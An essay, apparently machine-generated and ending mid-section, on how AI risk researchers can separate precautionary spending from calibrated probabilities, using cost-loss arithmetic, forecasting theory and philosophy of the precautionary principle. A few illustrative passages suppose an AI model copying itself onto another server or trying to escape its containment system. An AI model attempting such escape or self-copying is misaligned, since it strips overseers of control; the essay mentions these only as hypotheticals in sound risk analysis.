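# Precautionary policy and calibrated belief in AI risk research

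## What does it mean to act cautiously without expecting the worst?

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Many people in the field recommend precautions against outcomes they think are unlikely. This is normal, since most people who insure a house don't expect it to burn down. But critics suspect that people who spend years working to prevent a disaster come to think it more likely, or at least say in public that it is. People who sell AI products, or who want to protect a reputation for being level-headed, may be biased in the opposite direction.

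### The researchers and their two numbers

Some of these researchers work in safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work in universities, government bodies, or nonprofits like Redwood Research and METR, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 such labs to collect the field's papers. By one count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025.

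Much of their discussion takes place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is the web forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason explicitly with probabilities. Much of their funding comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts its grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024 (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder). In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat these overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community" held together by four activities: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and forums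 and career advice.

The two estimates people quote most are p(doom) and AI timelines. *p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% in September 2026, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Axios gives no time frame for Hinton's figure. People also differ over what counts as doom and whether the number assumes that somebody builds AI more capable than humans, so two p(doom)s are often not comparable. An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect, though in conversation people tend to reduce it to one date.

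People can agree that a danger deserves attention without agreeing on how likely it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

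### Belief, and how to judge it

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about ten of them. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but the coming century will happen only once. An outsider deciding how far to trust someone's p(doom) therefore has to look at the reasoning behind it, or at the person's record on other questions. This is why *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, come up so often in arguments about AI.

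An *inflated credence* is a probability higher than the person's evidence supports, whatever the outcome turns out to be. The election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance in 2016, just before Trump won. Scott Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, thinks Silver did about as well as anyone could with the information he had, and the result alone gives no reason to disagree. Likewise, if someone gives a disaster a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show that 10% was too high. A credence lower than the evidence supports is just as much a mistake as an inflated one.

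A *precautionary policy* is a measure against a harm that nobody has shown to be likely. The best-known defence of such measures is the precautionary principle, a family of rules against waiting for proof of harm. Toxicologists, for example, set a reference dose for humans by dividing the exposure that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. This does not mean they think people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* warns against confusing such defaults with judgments about the substance. An AI company does something similar if it restricts a model's answers about dangerous viruses before anyone has measured the model's *uplift*, which is how much more successful people with the model are at a task than a control group without it.

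### When a precaution is worth its cost

Meteorologists have a simple way of deciding how probable bad weather must be before somebody should act on the forecast. They call it the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to a paper by Ångström in 1922. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, set out the derivation. A person can pay a cost C for protection. Without protection, the bad event brings a loss L. Someone who always protects pays C every time. Someone who never does loses L in a fraction p of cases, where p is the probability of the event, and so pays pL on average. Protection is the cheaper course when C is less than pL, that is, when

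p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the *action threshold*, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, people whose threshold is below 10% should protect themselves and people whose threshold is higher should not, even though they all believe the same forecast.

A precaution can be worth taking even when the harm is very unlikely. A manager who can spend $4,000 on overnight staff to avert a $1 million loss from snow should do so whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.4%. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a similar argument about AI. He told the Wall Street Journal, as Futurism's *Final Destination* reports, that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, would be too much, given how bad either would be. One can accept this without thinking either outcome likely, but it doesn't settle which precautions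 to take. At 1%, a measure that reliably prevents the loss is worth taking if it costs less than a hundredth of that loss. If the measure works only one time in five, the risk must be five times as high to justify the same cost, and for many proposals about AI nobody knows how often they would work.

Suppose a person faces three equally probable losses of 100 each and decides separately whether to take a precaution against each one. The precautions cost 1, 10 and 40, and each entirely prevents its own loss. The net expected value of a precaution is the probability of the loss times 100, minus the cost.

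| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | Net value at a credence of 5% | Net value at a credence of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +4 | +49 |
| 10 | 10% | −5 | +40 |
| 40 | 40% | −35 | +10 |

At 5%, the person buys only the first precaution and comes out 4 units ahead on average. At 50%, all three look worth buying. If the evidence supports 5% but the person acts on an inflated 50%, they buy all three, for an average result of 4 − 5 − 35 = −36. The inflated estimate leaves them 40 units worse off on average, and it doesn't help with the first precaution, which was already worth buying at 5%.

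The harm from overestimating a risk depends on where the thresholds lie. Raising the estimate from 5% to 9% changes no decision in this example and costs nothing, but raising it to 12% adds the second precaution and costs 5. Underestimating the risk can be worse. If the evidence supports 50% and the person believes 5%, they skip two precautions worth a combined 50.

A person who is unsure whether 5% or 50% is right, and finds them equally plausible, has a credence of 27.5%. At that credence, the first two precautions are worth taking and the third is not. The person should not round the credence up for safety, because the threshold for each precaution already accounts for how bad the loss would be. Adding a margin to the probability would count the severity of the loss twice.

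Inflating the probability of harm can also hide differences between risks. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, gives the example of two pesticides. After one preliminary study of each, pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer and pesticide B shows no such signs. Regulators who assume the worst about both will spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik argues that it is better to give A a 0.9 probability of causing cancer and B 0.4 than to give both 1.0. He still thinks expected value alone justifies a great deal of caution towards new and transformative technologies.

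People who deliberately inflate a probability mostly do so because of their audience. Alexander complains that in early 2020 journalists heard "the coronavirus probably won't be a disaster" and saw no reason for alarm, when a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been the headline. People who reason this way in effect have one threshold, 50%, for everything. They take none of the three precautions if told the risk is 5%, but all three if told it is 50%. A speaker who knowingly inflates the figure to 50% is telling a *noble lie*, a falsehood told to the public for what the teller takes to be its own good. With these costs, the lie leaves the public worse off than silence would, at −36 compared with 0. If the cheap precaution had been the only one available, the lie would have left the public better off by 4, so arithmetic alone does not rule out lying.

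Listeners can try to correct for this. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that when forecasts are unreliable, the user should act once the stated probability reaches the value that corresponds to a true frequency of C/L. Users can estimate that value from past forecasts for rain, but there are no past cases for extinction. A listener who guesses at the correction and discounts every warning will also discount the honest ones.

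A related calculation applies when people must divide their effort among several possible futures. *Leverage* is how much good an effort does if a scenario comes true, and a scenario's *planning weight* is its probability multiplied by that leverage. Suppose a researcher thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving early and a 90% chance of arriving late. A year's work would do 12 units of good if it arrives early and 1 unit if it arrives late. The planning weights are 1.2 and 0.9, so the researcher should work on the early scenario even though they expect the late one.

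### Why a stated date may not be a best guess

Something similar happens when a person has to reduce an AI timeline to one date. For example, a researcher might give powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 12. She has to set a deadline for her safety work. Each year the work is late does 9 units of harm, and each year it is early does 1, because she had to rush.

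If she sets the date at the median, 12 years away, moving it one year earlier avoids a loss of 9 in the half of cases where AI would have come first and adds a loss of 1 in the other half, for an average gain of 4. She should keep moving it earlier until the expected gain and loss are equal. If F is the probability that AI arrives before the date, this happens when 9F = 1 − F, so F is 10% and her best date is 3 years away.

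Statisticians call a point like this a quantile, the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile, and it is the best single number only when errors in both directions are equally bad. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that some other quantile is the best point forecast when linear penalties are unequal, and that the mean is best when the penalty is squared. Where the danger lies in large values rather than early ones, the cautious quantile is a high one. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues find that the best level of protection is the 1 − C/L quantile, where C is the cost of a unit of protection and L is the loss it prevents. If C is a twentieth of L, that is the 95% quantile. The forecaster Liptay similarly told UnHerd, speaking about the pandemic, that a government should prepare for the 95% outcome and not the 50% one.

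The researcher's "three years" is therefore a decision that leaves her credences unchanged. But if she says "three years" to somebody who takes it for her median, she will mislead them. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who say that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters give a mean, some a median, and some a quantile that suits their own losses. He recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a particular quantity. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) goes further and reserves the word "forecast" for the full distribution.

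How forecasters rank can depend on the error measure used to grade them. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always reported the true mean, with a pessimist who reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). An early AI date that turns out wrong is therefore poor evidence of inflated belief unless we know what the date was meant to represent.

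### Two claims to test

The claim is that a person can keep caution separate from belief by first setting a credence on the evidence, and only then considering the stakes to decide what to do. The three-decision example shows that this is coherent, but not that it is the right way to form beliefs. The example starts with the credence p already fixed, and some philosophers think the stakes have a proper role in setting it.

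The practical claim is that people do keep their precautions separate from their expectations. Alexander offers some evidence for this. He used to survey the members of LessWrong, some of whom had signed up for cryonics, paying to have their brains frozen in the hope of later revival. Frequent users of the forum gave cryonics a 12% chance of working, and a comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. Alexander concludes that the two groups believed much the same thing, and that the frequent users were just more willing to act on a small chance of a huge benefit.

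I would be a stretch to rest much on those averages.

In the forum's next survey, only 13% of frequent users had signed up, so a group average mostly describes people who had not. One breakdown of that survey put the average credence at 26% among frequent users who had signed up and 12% among those who had not. Anyone who follows the threshold rule is more likely to sign up as their credence rises, so those who sign up will have a higher average credence even if everyone reasons perfectly. The gap therefore does not show that commitment distorts belief. To show distortion, someone would have to find that people's credences changed after they signed up, without any new evidence.

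Alexander's other, clearer example is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the coronavirus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", though it still might be, and she then wrote an article urging readers to stock up on food and supplies. She gave the disaster less than even odds but advised preparing for it anyway. However, she is only one person, and Alexander knew her and chose her because she had done well.

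There are reasons to doubt that a whole field does as well as Piper did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study by Ahmed and colleagues as a warning about a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks an intellectual monoculture. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who fear that colleagues worried about AI will read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour in models. Inside the companies, some of the pressure favours optimism instead. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" at the company than talk of its downsides.

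## Should high stakes change what a researcher believes?

The cost-loss rule starts from a credence and brings in the stakes afterwards. This works only if a researcher can arrive at the credence without considering how bad a mistake would be, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do this. Suppose a researcher has read the evidence and gives a 5% chance to an AI disaster within some agreed period. Should the 5% change when she then considers how bad the disaster would be?

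### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that scientists cannot keep the cost of error out of their work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
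3. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science.

*Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (Juzaszek, 2025) retells Rudner's main example, in which we want much stronger evidence that a possibly lethal drug is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not cause an uncontrollable reaction.

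A researcher who follows Rudner might accept "this AI system is safe" at 95% credence if the worst outcome is an embarrassing product, but not if it is a massacre. Her credence is the same in both cases, so Rudner's argument, even if sound, applies only to what she accepts. It would take a further argument to show that the stakes should change her 5% credence that the system is unsafe.

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to whoever has a decision to make. His reason was that one hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake does a different amount of harm in each, so the scientist has no single measure of harm to use. For example, whether an AI model can copy itself onto another server matters to its developer, an insurer and a regulator. A researcher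 who announces that it can't has chosen one standard of proof for all three, but if she reports a 5% probability that it can, each can apply their own threshold for action.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 5% probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. She could have kept checking, but she stopped because she thought the estimate was good enough, and how good it had to be depends on what people will use it for.

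A Bayesian can reply that having a credence is different from accepting a hypothesis about what one's credence is, much as being tired is different from concluding that one is tired. That seems right about the credence a researcher holds, but it is less convincing about the number she publishes, because she decided when to stop investigating and what to write down. It would be strange if the stakes had no influence on those decisions.

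But this concession to Rudner does little harm to calibration. High stakes give a researcher a reason to investigate further, and she can't know in advance whether that will raise or lower her estimate. Her estimate becomes biased if she rechecks only the results that point one way. Suppose 50 out of 100 models can do some dangerous task, and a test gives the wrong answer one time in ten in both directions. It flags 45 of the dangerous models and 5 of the harmless ones, which happens to add up to the correct total of 50. If she then retests only the models that passed, using a perfect test, she catches the 5 dangerous ones she had missed and her count rises to 55. A company that uses the perfect test only on the flagged models clears the 5 false alarms, and its count falls to 45, which is too low. Retesting the models that passed may well be the best way to decide which models to hold back,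 but it overestimates how many are dangerous.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers have to report their results. If a ministry asks the researcher to tick "negligible", "possible" or "likely", no box matches her credence of 5%, and she has to consider which misunderstanding would do more damage. She can reduce the problem by writing the number next to the box. Either way, she is choosing how to report a credence she already has.

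### Precaution as a rule for action

One way to make the precautionary principle precise is "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that makes the rule look silly. One option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two scenarios occurs. A person who follows maximin takes the first option, because 6 beats 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

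The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. A researcher who trusts her 5% estimate falls outside these limits. One who thinks her 5% is close to a guess might fall inside them, if she also had an option with a guaranteed and acceptable minimum. It isn't obvious that she has one. Halting AI research, for example, could mean losing medical advances, and somebody would have to argue that this loss was acceptable.

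The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that no version of the principle works as a rule for action. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out his proof, which concerns a person who has only rough ideas of what is more or less likely. Peterson shows that four conditions on this person's preferences contradict each other:

- *Precaution.* If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, she prefers the other, as long as the risks are not negligible.
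- *Trade-off.* If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance.* She does not prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world.
- *Order.* Her preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle.

In outline, the trade-off and precaution conditions conflict when a change to a policy reduces its fatal risk but worsens its ordinary results by just enough to offset the gain. The trade-off condition implies that the old and new policies are equally good, while the precaution condition implies that the new one is better. Peterson concludes that the precaution condition must be rejected.

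Boyer-Kassem would rather give up the trade-off. People who invoke the precautionary principle tend to think that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, so they would reject the trade-off. He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. And the proof assumes that the decision maker can list every possible outcome, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when she can't.

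These are fair objections to the proof, but someone who thinks no ordinary benefit can ever compensate for a higher risk of extinction would have to give up nearly everything for a tiny reduction in that risk. Anyone who uses the cost-loss rule accepts trade-offs, and so sides with Peterson. The researcher can accept them too and still be very cautious at 5%, provided the precautions require a small enough sacrifice relative to the harm they prevent.

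A related dispute is about how much evidence a precaution needs. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson think that we need less certainty before acting when the threatened harm is graver. In a later reply to a critic, they imagine evidence that an experimental reactor could melt down, killing ten people in one version of the case and ten billion in the other. Weaker evidence would surely justify stopping the reactor in the second version. But the gravity of a harm depends on whose interests count. A regulator may see the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species as a disaster, while a construction company that wants to build there may not. Carter and Peterson conclude that if the standard of evidence varies with the harm, we also need a rule for whose interests set it, and they find no good one.

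They were answering Steglich-Petersen, who points out in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* that people weighing costs in public policy always have to settle whose interests count, and normally do so through politics. Once they have settled that, the standard of evidence raises no new question. His argument seems the stronger one. In the cost-loss rule, ten billion deaths make L larger and the threshold C/L smaller. People can disagree bitterly about L and still agree on the probability of a meltdown.

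### Believing what protects

In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), Peterson defends the precautionary principle as a guide to belief rather than action, and proposes three epistemic principles for medical decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks decision makers facing a risk should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true. He means this for decision makers, not scientists.

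One of the three principles is a preference for false positives, the view that it is better to believe wrongly that a substance does harm than to miss a real harm. The "ecumenical principle" requires decision makers to consider the views of all the experts when they disagree, not only the most prominent. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, quotes the rules that Peterson attaches to it: decision makers must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes. The third principle is "non-monotonicity", the claim that more information is not always better.

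Peterson's example is the Swedish drug regulator in 1999, when Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole. In rare cases the drug causes agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Estimates of this risk varied widely. According to Der Arzneimittelbrief, a German drug bulletin, an international study in 1986 put the excess risk at 1.1 cases per million users per week, while a later independent Swedish study found one case per 1,439 prescriptions. If a prescription covers about a week, the Swedish figure is more than 600 times as high.

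Under Peterson's rules, an official who faces experts who disagree this much may believe the more alarming ones. But she could withdraw the drug without believing them. Suppose she gives the high figure a 10% chance of being right and the low figure 90%. She should then expect about 70 cases per million weekly users, more than 60 times the international estimate. If other painkillers would serve most patients nearly as well, that could be enough to justify withdrawing the drug. The Swedish officials also had some direct evidence. *Utilization pattern of metamizole in northern Sweden and risk estimates of agranulocytosis* (2002) was a response to a cluster of cases in the country, and the researchers used reports that the authorities had received from 1996 to 1999.

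Regulators still disagree about metamizole. Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025) recounts that Sweden had already withdrawn the drug once, in 1975, and later allowed it again, and that the European Commission decided in late 2024 to keep it on the European market. So it would be a mistake to treat 1999 as a case where the protective belief turned out to be true.

It is also unclear which belief would protect patients, because those who can't get metamizole take other painkillers, which have dangers of their own. An official who leans towards believing the worst about every painkiller will have trouble choosing between them, as Tomasik's regulators did with their two pesticides. If she leans that way only about metamizole, she needs a reason to single it out, and the obvious reasons are evidence about its risks and benefits.

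Others object that always giving more weight to alarming evidence will distort people's picture of the world. The philosopher Stephen John replies that regulators and scientists have different aims. Regulators want to avoid harm, so a mistake that would damage science may be acceptable in regulation. This reply helps Peterson, but only a little in AI risk research, where the person who estimates the danger often also recommends what to do about it. If our researcher adopts a protective belief when she gives advice, she has to drop it before she makes her next forecast.

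Elkin objects to the rules about experts. Suppose one doctor gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and an equally reliable colleague gives it 90%. Averaging them to 60% hides how far apart they are, which is why Peterson avoids probabilities here. But his own rules handle disagreement worse. If one expert believes a claim and another believes its opposite, the rules let a decision maker pick either side and disregard the other expert, which the ecumenical principle was supposed to prevent. Elkin proposes keeping both numbers, 30% and 90%, as an "imprecise" credence.

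Elkin suggests, among other options, that a person with such a credence choose the act with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose the researcher is no longer sure of her 5% because a colleague she trusts as much as herself says 50%, and she could pay 40 to prevent a loss of 100. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 on her estimate and 50 on her colleague's, so under this rule she pays the 40. If she averaged the two estimates to 27.5%, she would decline. Under Elkin's rule she acts as her more worried colleague would, though she has not come to agree with him. That is a lot of caution to adopt because of one colleague's estimate, but she can at least see where it comes from.

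Non-monotonicity is the hardest of the three to defend. Everyone agrees that too much data can overwhelm a busy official. But *Challenging the Principle of Non-Monotonicity* (Verrax, 2012) quotes Peterson as claiming that ignorance about a random distribution can improve decisions even for an ideal person who processes unlimited information in almost no time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. His proof doesn't cover cases where other people react to what the decision-maker knows, and ignorance can be useful in those cases. But that would be a reason to avoid learning something, so it doesn't apply to a researcher who has already read her evidence.

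### Using a premise without believing it

Toxicologists who apply their safety factor of 100 act on an assumption that they need not believe. Several philosophers call this "acceptance". For L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. People can't choose their beliefs at will, but they can choose their premises. (Rudner used "accept" more loosely, for a scientist's verdict on a hypothesis.)

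Michael Bratman argues in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that people can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. He imagines planning a building project for which the contractor has given him a range of possible costs for each item. To decide whether he can afford the project, he assumes that every item will cost the most it could. If somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently.

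Asking a researcher what odds she would bet at can show whether she believes a premise or has only accepted it for her work. Say she is designing the computer system that will contain a new AI model, and she takes it as a premise that the model will try to escape. If she still gives the same low odds of an escape attempt as before she started the design, she has accepted the premise without believing it. If her odds have risen and she has learned nothing new about the model, working from the premise has changed what she believes.

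Acceptance has limited use, though, because an accepted premise has no probability attached. If she applies "the disaster will happen unless we prevent it" to the three precautions from the earlier table, she will buy all of them, although at 5% only the cheapest is worth its cost. She therefore needs the 5% to decide where to use the premise. Acceptance is a good way to carry out a decision she has already made on other grounds, such as designing a container that withstands a model's persistent attempts to escape, but she can't use it to decide how much to spend on the container.

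### Can the stakes change the belief itself?

Some philosophers think that the stakes bear directly on belief. They call this *pragmatic encroachment*, and Juzaszek explains it with a pair of cases from Keith DeRose. A man drives past his bank on a Friday and sees a long queue. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows that it will be open tomorrow, and drives home. The second case is the same, except that an important cheque will bounce if he doesn't deposit his pay before Monday. Now he says that he doesn't know, and goes in to check. DeRose stipulates that the man is equally confident both times. According to defenders of encroachment, he needs more evidence for a justified belief in the second case.

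Juzaszek applies this to law-making. He reads the precautionary principle as allowing political stakes to raise or lower the amount of evidence a legislature needs before it may believe something is dangerous. In the 1990s the British government had to decide whether to believe that "mad cow disease" was linked to a fatal brain disease in people, knowing that accepting the link could mean slaughtering millions of cattle. On Juzaszek's view, the amount of evidence it needed depended on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. He thinks this reconciles precaution with evidence-based law, since evidence is still the only thing that counts in favour of the belief.

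However, high stakes can either lower or raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. In Juzaszek's own example, an official has to decide whether to believe an asylum seeker's story. The danger of sending back a genuine refugee lowers the evidence required, and the political harm of accepting false claims raises it. Similarly, people who worry about AI could require less evidence to believe it is dangerous, and people who worry about losing its benefits could require more. If each side sets its own standard, both can read the same studies and be justified in believing opposite things, and no further study would settle the disagreement.

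Critics also object to the idea that a belief can lose its justification when the evidence hasn't changed. Juzaszek discusses Jaakko Hirvelä, who holds that the man at the bank may have good enough evidence and still have practical reasons to suspend judgment. Juzaszek replies that this view requires denying that people ever have a duty to believe what their evidence supports.

This dispute concerns outright belief, so it matters less for a researcher who states her beliefs as probabilities. She might say in casual conversation that AI won't cause a disaster, but she may not be entitled to treat that as settled when she advises on whether to release a model. Her credence that AI won't cause a disaster is 95% in both settings, so her forecasts would score the same. Lowering the standard for believing in danger is riskier. If she may believe "AI will cause a disaster" when her credence in it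 is 5%, she may believe something she thinks is 95% likely to be false. "AI is dangerous enough to justify precautions" is a different claim, and it can be true when the chance of disaster is 5%. Mixing up these two claims probably causes much of the confusion about who believes what in this field.

A more radical suggestion is that the stakes should change the credence itself. In *Stakes and Beliefs* (2010), Brad Armendt asks whether the strength of a belief may depend on what the believer thinks is at stake if it is true or false. The usual theories of credence assume that it doesn't.

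Suppose a researcher's credence in a disaster is 5% when little is at stake and 12% when a lot is. She then counts the severity of the loss twice, once in her credence and again when she weighs the outcomes. She can also be led into a certain loss of money. At 5%, she considers $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens. A trader buys a million of these tickets from her, one at a time, for a total of $5 million. He then sells her a single ticket that pays $100 million if the disaster happens, for $12 million, which she considers fair at 12%. She loses $7 million either way, because the payouts cancel if the disaster happens and no ticket pays out if it doesn't.

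A defender could reply that the stakes are no longer small by the millionth small ticket, and that her credence should have risen as she bought more. That would protect her from this particular trick. But then her stated probability would depend on what she had already bet, and a listener would need to know about those bets before learning anything about AI from it.

### Relying on fewer judgments

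There is still some truth in the idea that a 5% estimate is good enough for a small bet but not for a decision that affects everyone. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), the economist and philosopher Brian Hill explains this without having the stakes change anyone's credences. In his model, people have probability judgments and varying degrees of confidence in them. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence they should require in a judgment before relying on it.

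Suppose the researcher can pay $10 to prevent a loss of $100. Her best estimate of the loss's probability is 5%, but she is confident only that it lies between 1% and 20%. Because little is at stake, she uses her best estimate, expects to lose $5 without the precaution, and doesn't pay. If both amounts were a million times larger, she would rely only on the range and compare the options by their worst expected result within it. Without the precaution, that is a loss of $20 million, so she would pay the $10 million. Her best estimate is 5% and the cost-loss ratio is 10% in both cases, so under the cost-loss rule she would have declined both times.

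This is caution about the quality of an estimate, which people often confuse with caution about the size of the harm. Carter and Peterson encounter the difference when they ask which risks are small enough to ignore. If someone puts the risk from a chemical at one in a million but isn't sure of the estimate, multiplying the risk by her confidence would make it even smaller, which is absurd. Steglich-Petersen suggests instead calculating the probability that the chemical is safe. Another solution is to ask what the risk would be if the estimate were wrong. If she is 90% sure of one in a million, and would otherwise say one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times her first estimate.

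Doubt about a risk estimate isn't always a reason to raise it, though. Steglich-Petersen gives the example of a forecast of an 80% chance of thunderstorms that may be for the wrong city. Learning this gives the reader no reason to think storms are more likely. An estimate of one in a million can be too low by far more than it can be too high, while an estimate of 5% has some room for error in both directions.

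Someone who maximises expected value will say that Hill's model is too cautious, since she would average over the possibilities and treat the large decision the same way as the small one. Hill's approach also doesn't always favour the precaution. Suppose the precaution is a pause in AI development that could cost anywhere from $2 million to $40 million. If carrying on has an expected loss of at most $20 million, the same worst-case comparison leads the researcher to carry on.

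Hill's view is easier to combine with calibrated forecasting than the other views that give high stakes some role beyond setting the action threshold. The researcher can publish her 5% estimate and her range, and others can score the 5% alongside her other forecasts. But anyone who used the cost-loss rule to infer her credence from the $10 million precaution would conclude that it was at least 10%.

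## Do fear, caution and advocacy push probability judgments up?

In principle, a researcher can spend heavily to prevent a disaster while giving it only a 5% chance, but her caution may push her estimate up. Psychologists have looked for this kind of effect since the 1950s. Most of the early experiments can't show whether it exists, because the experimenters inferred people's probabilities from their choices. Someone who pays a lot to avoid a loss may think the loss is likely, or may simply hate losing. Later experimenters asked people for their probabilities directly.

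### Estimates of bad outcomes

People may lean towards whichever mistake would hurt less. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gathered evidence for this from several fields. In an earlier study, she and Denis Hilton asked people to put a number on phrases such as "slight chance". Most people gave a higher number to a slight chance of stomach trouble than to a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought themselves equally prone to both gave skin cancer the higher number. Weber's explanation is that a patient who underestimates the risk of cancer may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary appointments.

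The researcher whose median estimate for powerful AI was 12 years away deliberately erred on the side of caution when she set her deadline 3 years away. Weber thinks people routinely shift their estimates, up or down, to avoid whichever error would be more harmful. Weber's best example is an experiment in which Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner asked people for the "true" value of a used car, after telling them they were acting for the buyer or the seller. Everyone saw estimates from several sources. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates and the sellers' agents to the high ones.

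Weber illustrates the arithmetic with an old Volvo. A mechanic values it at $2,300 and an uncle who likes fixing cars values it at $1,800. The mechanic knows more, so his estimate gets a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's gets 0.3, for an average of $2,150. A buyer worries about paying too much, so he moves a weight of 0.25 from the higher estimate to the lower one and arrives at $2,025. A seller moves the same weight the other way and arrives at $2,275. The buyer and seller differ by $250 even though they have the same evidence and the same view of who is reliable. If AI researchers behave like this, someone whose job is to prevent a disaster and someone whose job is to release a product could read the same two reports on a model and arrive at different probabilities.

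Phrases like "slight chance" are poor evidence about belief, though. Doctors often soften bad news, so a patient who hears that cancer is "possible" may assume a higher probability than the word suggests. But in at least one study, by Fischer and Jungermann, people read the same phrase as a lower probability when the event was more severe.

Studies of real events have a different problem, because the worst events also tend to be rare. In one dataset, radiographers overestimated the chance that a mass was malignant. Weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe storms. Severity could explain both results, but so could rarity, since people generally overestimate the chance of rare events, including harmless ones. The same ambiguity would affect any comparison between p(doom) and estimates of milder outcomes.

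Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided both problems by showing people the probability. Online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells representing the trees in an orchard, with one colour marking trees that had bad apples. They estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. The grid was too large to count in the time they took. For half of the volunteers the bad apples tasted sour, and for the other half they were fatally poisonous. Everyone saw the same three grids, in which few, about half or nearly all of the trees had bad apples.

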